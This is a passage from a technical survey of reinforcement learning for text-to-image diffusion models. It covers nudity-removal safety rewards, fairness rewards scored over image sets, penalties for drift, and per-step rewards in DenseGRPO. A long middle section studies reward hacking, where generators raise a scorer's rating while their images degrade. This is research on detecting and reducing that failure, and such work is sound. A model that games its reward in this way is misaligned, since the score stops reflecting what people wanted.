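An image classifier that recognises nudity or violence can serve as a reward almost unchanged. If it gives the finished image a probability p of being unsafe, the reward can be 1 − p. Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026) used this formula to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*. The formula doesn't include the prompt, so a picture of an empty room would score close to 1 whatever the user had asked for. Most developers therefore add a second reward for matching the prompt.

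Training with a safety classifier can also change the images a model generates for harmless prompts. In an early trial, *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) fine-tuned a model with feedback from a classifier of sexual and other "not safe for work" images. Before training, the prompt "swimsuit" mostly produced people wearing swimsuits. Afterwards it produced swimsuits laid flat, without people.

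### ForceForget: removing nudity from Stable Diffusion

In *ShieldDiff*, Han, Mohamed and Li (2024) trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on the sum of a nudity detector's score and the CLIP similarity between image and prompt. Without the CLIP term, the model lost image quality and followed prompts less well. In *ForceForget*, Han and Li (2026) extended the idea on the same base model, using DDPO's policy gradient with clipping.

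Their safety reward takes two outputs of an image classifier:

safety = P(neutral) − 2 × P(pornographic)

An image with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 scores 0.3, and one with 0.2 and 0.7 scores −1.2. For the second reward, a captioning model describes the image and a filter deletes the sexual words, so that "a nude woman with blond hair" becomes "a woman with blond hair". CLIP then measures how well the image matches the cleaned caption and the fixed text "a photo of person wearing cloth". Han and Li rescaled the safety and alignment rewards to between 0 and 1 and added them with equal weights.

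This alignment reward doesn't use the user's prompt either. Almost any clear picture matches its own caption, so the fixed text, rather than the caption, probably keeps people in the images. Leaving out the prompt mattered little during training, because the only prompts were the single words "nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic". Training took about 12 GPU hours.

The test used I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts and had no role in training, found 810 in the original model's images and 38 in the trained model's. Excluding feet, bellies and armpits, the count fell from 435 to 10. The I2P prompts are mostly descriptive sentences, so what the model learned from four words carried over to very different wording. On three collections of prompts designed to get around safety measures, at least 99.6% of the images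 contained no detected nudity.

Ordinary images got somewhat worse. On 6,000 captions from MS-COCO, CLIP agreement between images and captions fell from 31.33 to 30.53, and FID, for which lower is better, rose from 19.59 to 26.73. The model could still draw particular people. A recognition program identified the right celebrity in 90.7% of test portraits.

Han and Li also trained with each reward alone for 50 rounds. With only the safety reward, 96.1% of images for sexual I2P prompts had no detected nudity, but CLIP agreement on ordinary captions fell from 31.05 after ten rounds to 29.84 after 50. With only the alignment reward, agreement stayed at about 31.0 and the share without detected nudity reached 93.9%. The small difference in these shares makes sense because the alignment reward favors clothed people and so partly rewards safety.

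The weights had a larger effect. Penalising the pornographic score once instead of twice lowered the share without nudity from 98.0% to 82.9%. Doubling the weight of the whole safety reward unexpectedly lowered it too, to 82.0%, so results may vary a good deal between runs. The weights are also the same for mildly and highly unsafe prompts, which Han and Li name as the method's main limitation.

### A safety reward without a classifier

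Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, changed the prompt inside the reward. They took text embeddings from HPSv2, averaged those of safe descriptions, subtracted the average for unsafe ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, v, is a direction from unsafe towards safe. A prompt counts as unsafe if its embedding points away from v, and its reward is then:

R = e(image) · normalise(e(prompt) + 0.5·v)

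Suppose embeddings had two numbers, with v = (0, 1) and an unsafe prompt at (0.8, −0.6). Adding 0.5·v to the prompt gives (0.8, −0.1), or about (0.99, −0.12) after scaling to length 1. An image at (0.8, −0.6), which matches the original prompt perfectly, now scores 0.87, and a more neutral image at (1, 0) scores 0.99. Without the shift, they would have scored 1 and 0.8, so the shift reverses their order while still rewarding images related to the prompt.

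Kumar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 with GRPO on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and 7,100 harmless ones about objects, counts and positions. NudeNet detections on I2P fell from 646 to 31. Q16, a general classifier of inappropriate images, flagged 18.1% of images, down from 48.9%. For violence, the share fell from 46.3% to 17.3%, although none of the unsafe training prompts targeted violence. CLIP agreement hardly changed, but FID on ordinary captions rose from 37.4 to 52.3. They attribute most of this rise to training on the model's own images.

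They also tested a pure penalty, the negative of the CLIP similarity between the image and an unsafe prompt. The average unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID rose from 90.9 to 167.5 and CLIP agreement fell from 27.1 to 23.3. With the shifted prompt, the unsafe score was 0.002, FID was 98.5 and CLIP agreement was 28.7. The penalty run had no harmless training prompts, which probably contributed to its worse FID and CLIP agreement.

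A vision-language model can also supply a penalty. Kumar and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from another CLIP-based reward whenever LLaVA judged that an image matched an unsafe description. This lowered the unsafe score from 0.246 to 0.151 but raised FID from 99.6 to 103.4.

### Why rare harm gives little signal

Suppose that 1% of a model's images for a prompt are unsafe, and that GRPO training samples 24 images at a time. The probability that all 24 are safe is 0.99^24, or about 79%. When they are all safe, a yes-or-no reward gives every image the same score, so all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal about safety.

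About 19% of groups contain exactly one unsafe image. In such a group, with a reward of 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, the mean is 0.958 and the standard deviation 0.200, so the unsafe image gets an advantage of −4.8 and each safe one 0.21. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives the rare unsafe image a large weight. But a group would need about 300 images to have a 95% chance of containing one. Successful training makes unsafe images even rarer, and at an unsafe rate of 0.1%, about 98% of groups of 24 contain none.

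One remedy is to use a graded score, such as the classifier's probability, which differs slightly even among safe images, so the scores in a group are never all identical. If the most revealing of 24 acceptable pictures scores 0.10 and the rest score 0.02, training steers the model away from revealing pictures before any unsafe one appears. But if all the scores lie between 0.001 and 0.003, standardisation enlarges differences that may be only noise, a problem that *Pref-GRPO* calls "illusory advantage".

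The other remedy is to choose prompts that often produce harm. If 30% of a prompt's images are unsafe, only about one in 5,000 groups of 24 contains no unsafe images. All the experiments here select prompts in some way. Vysotskyi and colleagues, for example, used captions of images from a dataset of explicit and borderline pictures. Selection can go too far, because a prompt that produces 99% unsafe images gives as little yes-or-no signal as one that produces 1%. The original model's average unsafe score of 0.99 in the SafeDiffusion-R1 tests suggests that many of those prompts were close to this extreme, where a graded reward is again useful. Results on selected prompts also don't show how well training prevents accidental harm from everyday prompts. Results on I2P don't show this either, because its prompts also tend to produce harm.

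Even when a group contains an unsafe image, the final score doesn't show which denoising steps were responsible. To reduce this problem, Vysotskyi and colleagues learned a baseline for each step, much as DPOK does. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) leaves the generator unchanged and trains a small controller that, every few steps, sets how strongly to suppress unsafe content. The controller's final reward combines the LAION aesthetic score, a penalty for unsafe content and CLIP agreement with the prompt.

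Training used 1,400 unsafe and 1,400 ordinary prompts, and testing used 647 other unsafe prompts. Without fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion v1.5 produced unsafe images 41% of the time. Fine-tuning with only the final reward reduced this to 31%, and adding a reward for lowering the unsafe score during denoising reduced it to 19%. The denoising reward alone gave 22%, but FID worsened from 15.8 to 18.4.

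### Comparison with other safety methods

Developers can also filter the training data, train on pairs of safe and unsafe images, edit the model to remove a concept, or block unsafe images after generation. Few studies compare these approaches directly, and the comparisons are often uneven.

- **Filtered data.** Stable Diffusion v2.1, which its developers retrained on filtered data, still produced 485 detections on I2P in Han and Li's test, compared with 810 for v1.4. The two models also differ in other ways.
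- **Output filters.** In the ShieldDiff tests, a standard safety filter left 82% of results free of nudity on sexual I2P prompts and 58% on prompts from DiffusionDB. ShieldDiff reached about 98% on both, but the same detector supplied its training reward and the test results.
- **Preference pairs.** Kumar and colleagues list 425 detections for Safe-DPO, a method trained on such pairs, and 31 for their own. The Safe-DPO model started from Stable Diffusion v2.1 and theirs from v1.4, so the gap doesn't isolate the training method.
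- **Concept removal.** SAeUron, which suppresses concepts in the model's internal signals, had 18 detections. Vysotskyi and colleagues' model had 40, and also slightly lower CLIP agreement (30.27 against 30.89). A variant of SafeDiffusion-R1 reached 15, but Q16 still flagged 33% of its images, almost twice the rate of the main version.

Reinforcement learning therefore has no clear lead over the best concept-removal methods. Even the baseline is uncertain, because three of these papers report 810, 743 and 646 detections for Stable Diffusion v1.4 on I2P with the same detector and threshold. *Scissorhands* (2024) also reports many false positives from NudeNet on I2P images.

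Little work has been published on safety rewards. Most experiments deal with nudity, and most use versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022. The GRPO survey by Liu and colleagues lists nine research directions in text-to-image generation, and safety is not one of them. The rewards listed for Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, a large system from 2026, don't include one for safety either.

### Fairness as a property of a set

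If a model draws every dentist with light skin, no single picture is at fault. The bias appears only across many pictures, so a function of one image x0 can't measure it. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, therefore scored sets of images. They generated 16 images for each prompt and used a classifier to sort them into four skin-tone categories. With s_a for the share of images in category a, the reward is:

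R = −√( Σ (s_a − 1/4)² )

Four images in each category give 0, the best possible score. A split of 13, 1, 1 and 1 gives −0.65, and 16 images in one category give −0.87. An unbiased generator would still average about −0.2, because 16 random draws rarely split evenly.

Each of the 16 images receives the score of the whole set. In the 13-1-1-1 example, the three less common images get the same low reward as the other 13, so the credit-assignment problem extends across images as well as denoising steps. Ordinary GRPO would get no training signal from 16 equal rewards. Zhang and colleagues standardised rewards across a batch of 128 prompts, which compares balanced sets with unbalanced ones. Over many batches, images that improve the balance appear more often in high-scoring sets.

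The training prompts were captions of Pinterest pictures of people, without terms for race or ethnicity. On new prompts for portraits of people in 100 occupations, the distance from an even split fell from 0.556 to 0.453. The images were still far from balanced, since a set of 16 split 10, 2, 2 and 2 would have a distance of 0.433.

Later methods give each image its own credit. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) groups similar images and adds a bonus that shrinks with the size of an image's group, so an image alone in its group gets 13 times the bonus of one in a group of 13. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) starts from how much a set would lose without the image. The set loses nothing if one of 13 similar images is removed, but it loses a whole category if the only image in that category is removed.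 The full method averages this measure over many smaller sets and subtracts a baseline, so repetitive images can get negative credit.

In one study, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained to cover five categories of perceived race and tested on 200 new occupation prompts. The fairness score is 1 for an even split and 0 if all images fall into one category. Measured with a vision-language model not used in training, the score rose from 0.286 to 0.644, compared with 0.385 for a method that counts images per category. PickScore and the LAION aesthetic score rose slightly.

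### Human preference against fairness

Zhang and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward, using 1.5 million user prompts. Instead of adding a KL penalty, they kept training on ordinary captioned images. People preferred the fine-tuned model's images to the original model's 80.3% of the time. ReFL reached a higher ImageReward score on user prompts than their policy-gradient method (1.29 against 0.85), but people ranked the policy-gradient images first among five methods and ReFL's fourth.

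They then compared models trained on a single reward with a model trained on all three of their rewards. The third is an object detector's confidence that the requested objects are present.

| Training reward | ImageReward | Object detection | Distance from even skin-tone split (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 2) | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| Human preference | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
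| Object detection | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Skin-tone balance | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
| All three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

Training on human preference alone made the skin-tone imbalance worse, and training on balance alone lowered both other scores. Joint training avoided most of this conflict. It used separate prompts for each reward and updated the model on each in turn, rather than adding the three rewards together.

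## Rising scores and worsening images: an experiment on reward hacking

Training on a score can raise it while the pictures get worse, as happened with DDPO's aesthetic reward and with Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty. Yunqi Hong and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied this problem in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained copies of one generator on different rewards and tracked each copy's performance on scores it had not been trained on.

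The generator was Janus-Pro, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It is autoregressive, meaning that it builds an image one small piece at a time, much as a language model generates text. The main limit of the study is that Janus-Pro has no denoising steps. The results are good evidence about the scorers, which are applied only to finished images, but weaker evidence about how a diffusion model would respond to them.

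### One generator, four rewards

The first copy trained on HPS, the preference model called HPSv2 above. The second trained on Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for objects named in text. The third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and the fourth used HPS and Grounding DINO together. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but the scores in the HPS run began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

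When the reward was Grounding DINO or ORM, the reward score rose steadily, while HPS, the LAION aesthetic score and DeQA fell. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but made the images match their prompts less well. PickScore did not rise consistently in any run. Since PickScore and HPS both predict which images people choose, a real gain in appeal would probably have raised both.

The images changed in ways that fit each reward. HPS training produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, while the two alignment rewards produced simple scenes of one or two objects. Under every reward, the images also contained broken structures, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images still had over-saturated colours and broken structures.

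### Which scorers notice a broken picture

To find out why no reward discouraged these defects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair had the same prompt, and people had labelled one as free of artifacts and the other as having them. A scorer received 1 point when it scored the clean image higher and half a point for a tie. They also tested MANIQA, a network that rates image quality without using the prompt.

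| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Broken image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

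Guessing on 202 pairs would usually give an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57, so HPS and DeQA did no better than chance. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA did worse, which suggests a slight tendency to score the broken images higher. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in about 70% of pairs, but when their scores differed, they were right about three times in four. A detector that still recognises a bent racket as a racket is unlikely to give it a lower score.

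The Flow-GRPO experiments used DeQA to check for loss of quality, so the result for DeQA also affects how to interpret them. DeQA may detect blur and damaged textures well, but a steady score does not rule out extra limbs.

### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues built their own scorer, ArtifactReward, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. Instead of training its weights, they searched for a better question to ask it, using about 200 labelled images:

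1. The model answers a first, simple question about whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts.
2. A language model looks at examples that it got wrong, suggests reasons, and rewrites the question.
3. The search keeps the versions that give the correct answers the highest probability, and repeats the process.

One resulting question includes instructions to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the model's probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.15 and "no" 0.45, the image scores 0.75. The comparison in the table somewhat favours ArtifactReward because it is the only scorer that its developers tuned on examples of this task.

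They then added ArtifactReward to each of the four training rewards. On WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge, GPT-4o rated the realism of the results:

| Training reward | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
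| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Realism rose in every case. Aesthetic ratings usually fell, most clearly after HPS training (from 0.653 to 0.582 for the larger model), which the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colours.

The table also gives mixed evidence of reward hacking. GPT-4o rated every trained copy of the small model as more realistic than the original, even those trained without ArtifactReward. The clearest case of hacking is the large model trained on HPS, whose aesthetic rating rose from 0.553 to 0.653 while its realism and match with the prompt fell. GPT-4o and ArtifactReward are both vision-language models, so they may miss some of the same defects.

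### The same pattern in diffusion models

Diffusion models show similar changes. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) describes over-saturated colours, exaggerated features, unnatural layouts and a loss of variety. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that hacking is usually worse with rewards that a program can check, and can begin very early in training. It reports that backgrounds disappear or become simpler, and the same structures recur. In *Reward Score Matching* (2026) the effect was mild. PickScore fell slightly late in GenEval training, probably because GenEval's detector gives higher scores to simple, unambiguous images, but the images matched their prompts better.

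In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger drop. They tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after training on text rendering with DiffusionNFT, a faster alternative to Flow-GRPO. Text accuracy reached 0.97, but the average ImageReward score on other prompts fell from 0.87 to −0.81. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size predicts an 84% chance that the original model's image is preferred.

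Part of this drop may come from the sampling method. DiffusionNFT trains without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the prompt's influence. A related method, AWM, scored −0.64 on ImageReward without guidance and 0.96 with it, at nearly the same text accuracy, but guidance also made its images over-saturated.

### Penalties for drift

A KL penalty protects image quality, but it also slows learning and discourages the generator from producing images that the original model rarely produced. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to Flow-GRPO, intended to preserve quality while reducing these drawbacks.

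The first change penalises only suspicious images. Suppose an image beats 90% of its batch on text accuracy, but only 30% on the LAION aesthetic score and 50% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is 0.9 − (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. The penalty applies to the roughly 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. The second change replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the drift passes a threshold, or after 100 updates at the latest. The third multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its most similar neighbour in the group, so a good image that differs from the rest counts for more.

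The table compares this with ordinary training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Text runs lasted 600 steps and GenEval runs lasted 2,000. The runs with an ordinary KL penalty also computed the advantage without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Training | Task score | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 text, 0.63 GenEval | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 0.61 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
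| Text, KL penalty | 0.86 | 0.90 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.81 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO came close to the task scores of the unpenalised runs and avoided most of their losses on other measures. But two of those measures are not fully independent of its training, since ImageReward helped choose which images to penalise and the diversity measure uses the same image network as the diversity bonus. HPSv3 is a more independent check, and its score after GenEval training was still below the original model's. The ordinary KL runs might also have caught up with more training, as they did in Flow-GRPO's own tests, so the table mainly shows that GARDO is faster.

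A counting test gives better evidence that penalties limit how much a model improves. He and colleagues trained on prompts for one to nine objects and tested on prompts for ten, which the original model drew correctly 1% of the time. Accuracy reached 9% with β = 0.04, 27% with β = 0.01, 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO.

Replacing the reference model is also risky, because many small drifts can add up without limit. Zhu and colleagues also use a reference that follows the generator. When it followed too quickly, the images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds. They add a second penalty, proportional to the reward, that always compares the generator with the original model. An image with a reward of 0.9 gets three times the penalty weight of one with 0.3, so the generator can change bad images freely but can't push good ones much further. After GenEval training, their model scored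 0.93, and its aesthetic score (5.44) was slightly above the original's (5.39). On text it did no better than Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty, although it trained much faster.

The right strength also varies between models. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), SDXL gave good images at a strength of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down there and did best at 0.1. Testing each strength took 32 hours on an H100 processor.

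Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that tuning the penalty strength also has a limit. Because hacking gets worse as training continues, they compared models at the same task score rather than after the same number of steps. With RAM, a fast method that uses a KL-style penalty, a strength of 2 reached 0.96 on GenEval, a strength of 3 reached only 0.95, and a strength of 4 did not reach 0.95.

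Their remedy is an extra reward for each image:

bonus = average distance to the generator's other images − average distance to the original model's images

The first term discourages near-copies, and the second keeps the images close to what the original model would produce. At a GenEval score of 0.96, this bonus and two related ones raised diversity from 0.174 to between 0.193 and 0.225, and made each training step 3% to 9% longer. Much of the loss remained, since the original model's diversity was 0.302. Passaro and colleagues point out that staying close to the original model preserves its biases.

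### Several rewards at once

Adding a second reward helps when it measures what the first one ignores. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, adding HPS to a GenEval reward kept the requested objects and gave them richer surroundings. A second reward helps less when neither reward reliably detects a defect. In the UCLA study, the generator trained on HPS and Grounding DINO together still drew broken structures. Extra rewards can also slow training. When He and colleagues weighted text accuracy at 0.8 and two quality scores at 0.1 each, text accuracy rose much more slowly than with GARDO.

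Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, blame hacking partly on using one target for all prompts. The highest score a good image can reach differs from prompt to prompt, so they argue that a common target pushes some images beyond what is realistic. In the loss they criticise, however, the target is a constant and has no effect on the gradient. Their more convincing argument is that ordinary training keeps pushing the score up even when an image is already as good as it can be.

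Their method sets separate targets for each prompt. Before training, the generator makes 50 images per prompt. The method keeps an image unless another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The kept images form the Pareto frontier. If three images score (0.8, 0.5), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.4), the first two form the frontier and the third lies behind it. Optimal transport, which matches two sets of points with the smallest total penalty, then assigns the weaker images to targets on the frontier. Training backpropagates through the last two denoising steps, so the method does not use a policy gradient.

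Ba and colleagues began with four scorers. CLIP and HPS predicted human choices with 60% and 73% accuracy, while two newer scorers, ICT and HP, reached about 88%. ICT and one of the two test datasets came from an earlier paper by Ba's group. During training, GPT-4o checked sample images at intervals. If it detected early signs of collapse, the system removed the weak scorer responsible and restored an earlier version of the model. A later stage updated the frontier with new images, using only the strong scorers.

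On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, 17.1% of the final images beat the original model's on all four scores. The figure was 13.7% after training on HP alone and 13.4% with the best fixed weighting of all four scorers, so one good scorer was about as useful as a weighted sum that included two weak ones.

### Changing the reward model

A reward model becomes unreliable when the generator makes images unlike any in the reward model's training data. Continuing to train the reward model on the generator's latest output can help. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) does this for images by training the reward model in competition with the generator. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, tested the idea on Wan2.1, a video generator. Their scorer scores noisy intermediate videos instead of finished ones, which reduces the compute needed for training but speeds up reward hacking.

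With a fixed scorer, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 in 1,000 steps, while a measure of movement fell from 68 to 28 as the generator learned to make nearly still videos. Updating the scorer was not enough to prevent this. When the generator was trained simply to get a high score from the updated scorer, movement rose to 90 and then fell to 19 by step 750.

CoRe updates the scorer ten times for every update of the generator, using the generator's current output along with good and bad real videos. It also changes the generator's goal to matching the score and internal features of a good real video for the same prompt, so scoring higher than the real video brings no benefit. After 600 steps, movement was at 87, though image quality had fallen from 67.9 to 64.4. This remedy requires suitable real videos for the training prompts.

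Another option is to smooth the scorer without retraining it. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for methods that follow the scorer's gradient. Training on the original scorer raised HPSv2.1 but lowered other measures, while training on the smoothed scorer improved them all.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the images deteriorate, as the DDPO researchers did by looking through saved models. This can work well. In the CoRe experiments, the run that later collapsed had an average quality score of 83.6 at step 300, close to CoRe's 84.1 and above the original model's 81.4. But the right moment can be easy to miss. In a run with a higher learning rate, movement fell from 71 to 17 between steps 400 and 450, while the aesthetic score rose.

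A person or a model must therefore keep checking the images. Ba and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human experts on whether hacking had occurred in 90.5% of 200 test cases. Each check cost 1.5 cents. They argue that early stopping leaves the causes of hacking in place, so their system removes a scorer before it resumes training.

### What human raters prefer

Most of the evidence for these remedies, including all of GARDO's results, comes from using one automatic score to check another. Passaro and colleagues did not use ImageReward or PickScore to measure hacking because neither can detect a loss of variety.

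Ba and colleagues had ten annotators compare images for 300 prompts on visual appeal and match with the prompt. The annotators preferred the Pareto-guided model to the original in 76% of comparisons, to a model trained on HP alone in 61%, and to one trained on a weighted sum of all four scorers in 80%. They also preferred it to a model trained on HPS in 74%, although the HPS-trained model had the higher HPS score (0.299 against 0.293). In the earlier user study of Flux.1-dev, too, people did not prefer the model with the higher score.

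People also see fewer differences than a scorer measures. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) compared a video generator before and after training. VideoAlign, an automatic preference model, rated the trained version higher in 53% of pairs and the original higher in 36%. Sixteen annotators made 9,600 blind judgements of how well the videos matched their prompts, and apparently chose the trained version in 29%, the original in 17% and neither in 54%. Excluding ties, the trained version won about 60% of the time with both VideoAlign and the annotators.

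## Giving each denoising step its own reward: DenseGRPO

Flow-GRPO gives every step of a trajectory the same advantage, calculated from the finished image. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead estimate how much each step raised or lowered the finished image's likely score, and reward the step for that change. This is difficult because most scorers can judge only finished images, and every earlier image still contains noise.

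### The ideal step reward

The ideal advantage for a step is its own contribution, V(x_(t-1)) − V(x_t). The value function V(x_t) is the average final score over all the ways the current generator could finish the picture from x_t.

Computing V exactly is impossible in practice because each noisy image has too many possible endings to check. A program could estimate V by finishing the picture many times with fresh random noise and averaging the scores, but this takes a lot of computation. A ten-step trajectory has ten unfinished states, counting the starting noise, and completing each of them once takes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 further steps. With 16 random completions per state, judging the trajectory would take 880 steps, compared with ten to generate it.

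### Finishing each intermediate image

*DenseGRPO* completes each state x_t only once, by running the deterministic ODE sampler from x_t to a clean image. An ordinary reward model gives this image a score R_t, and the reward for the step from x_t to x_(t-1) is the gain R_(t-1) − R_t.

Suppose a trajectory has three steps. Completing the starting noise gives an image that scores 21.0. Completing the images after the first and second steps gives 21.6 and 21.4, and the finished image scores 22.0. The gains are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.6. They add up to 1.0, the difference between the last score and the first, so the trajectory gets no credit for lucky starting noise.

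Under Flow-GRPO, all three steps would receive a positive advantage if 22.0 were above the group's average. DenseGRPO instead compares the images' gains separately at each step. If three other images changed by 0.1, 0.3 and −0.4 at the second step, the mean change across the four images is −0.05, and this image's second step gets an advantage of about −0.56. Its first and third steps can still get positive advantages.

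R_t approximates V(x_t), because it is the score of one possible ending and V is the average score over many. If half of the random endings spell a sign correctly and score 1, and the rest score 0, V is 0.5, but the deterministic ending scores either 1 or 0. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* describes the deterministic ending as an average of the random ones, which is only loosely true. With very small steps, the two samplers produce the same distribution of images, so R_t and V have the same average over many states, but they can differ widely for a single state.

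DenseGRPO checks R_t by comparing it with the final PickScore of the same trajectory. The two were close, and the images kept much the same ranking from step to step. This is weak evidence that R_t is accurate, because the final score also depends on randomness at later steps, so even a perfect estimate of V would not match it. The steady ranking may instead mean that the starting noise causes much of the difference between images.

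### Adjusting the noise at each step

With the true V, the gains at any step would average to zero, because V(x_t) is already the average over all the step's possible outcomes. But in a test of DenseGRPO with PickScore at Flow-GRPO's usual noise level, a = 0.7, every trajectory lost points at the second-to-last step. A likely cause is the surplus noise that Wang and Yu found in this sampler. A random step near the end leaves grain that the remaining step can't remove, while the deterministic sampler adds none.

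Lowering a to 0.5 brought gains and losses closer to balance. Raising it to 0.8 produced more variety at the first step but a worse imbalance near the end. DenseGRPO therefore sets a separate noise level for each step before training:

1. A program generates many trajectories and calculates the gain at every step.
2. If the numbers of gains and losses at a step differ by less than two, the program raises the noise there by 0.01. Otherwise it lowers the noise by 0.01.
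3. The program repeats this, and training then uses the resulting levels without further changes.

DenseGRPO raises the noise if there are 12 gains and 12 losses, and lowers it if there are 4 gains and 20 losses. The goal is to get as much variety as possible without making most random draws harmful.

*DenseGRPO* argues that a step provides no positive guidance if every image in the group loses reward there. GRPO partly avoids this problem by subtracting the group's mean, which gives a positive advantage to the images that lost least, but training can then only favour the least harmful of several harmful draws. In a direct comparison, the adjusted noise led to a higher PickScore than using a = 0.7 for every step. Even without the adjustment, DenseGRPO beat Flow-GRPO, so the step rewards helped on their own.

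### Higher rewards and some loss of quality

The main experiments trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO's group size, number of steps and KL penalties.

| Training reward | Method | Score on the trained task | LAION aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| GenEval | DenseGRPO | 0.97 | 5.33 | 3.83 | 1.02 |
| Text accuracy | Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
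| Text accuracy | DenseGRPO | 0.95 | 5.31 | 4.02 | 0.91 |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |
| PickScore | DenseGRPO | 24.64 | 6.35 | 4.06 | 1.41 |

PickScore improves most clearly, partly because the other two tasks left little room for improvement. Some of the PickScore gap may come from differences in training, though. The Flow-GRPO figures come from the original experiments, and the rerun in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* reached a PickScore of 24.02 with Flow-GRPO. The rerun's test was not easier, since the untrained model scored 21.44 on it, compared with 21.72 in the original.

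DeQA, which rates visual distortions, was lower with DenseGRPO on all three tasks. After preference training it was 4.06 instead of 4.22, about the same as the original model's 4.07. After GenEval training it was 3.83, clearly below the original model's score. *DenseGRPO* acknowledges slight reward hacking and suggests that a more precise signal also makes it easier to overfit the scorer. The higher aesthetic and ImageReward scores after preference training are only limited evidence against reward hacking, because those scorers measure much the same thing as PickScore.

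Completing the images also takes time. With full completions, 20 training steps took 19 GPU hours. Completions of at most two steps reduced this to 13 hours, and one-step completions to 11. But the one-step version did worse than Flow-GRPO, which has no step rewards. A one-step jump from a noisy image produces a poor picture, unlike those the scorer was trained on. Full completions gave the best results even with equal GPU time.

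Another test used R_(t-1) itself as each step's reward instead of the gain, and this also beat Flow-GRPO. This reward removes the effect of luck at later steps but keeps the effect of luck at earlier ones, while DPOK's learned baseline does the reverse. The gain removes both effects because it is the difference between two scores.

### Shorter completions and the size of the gains

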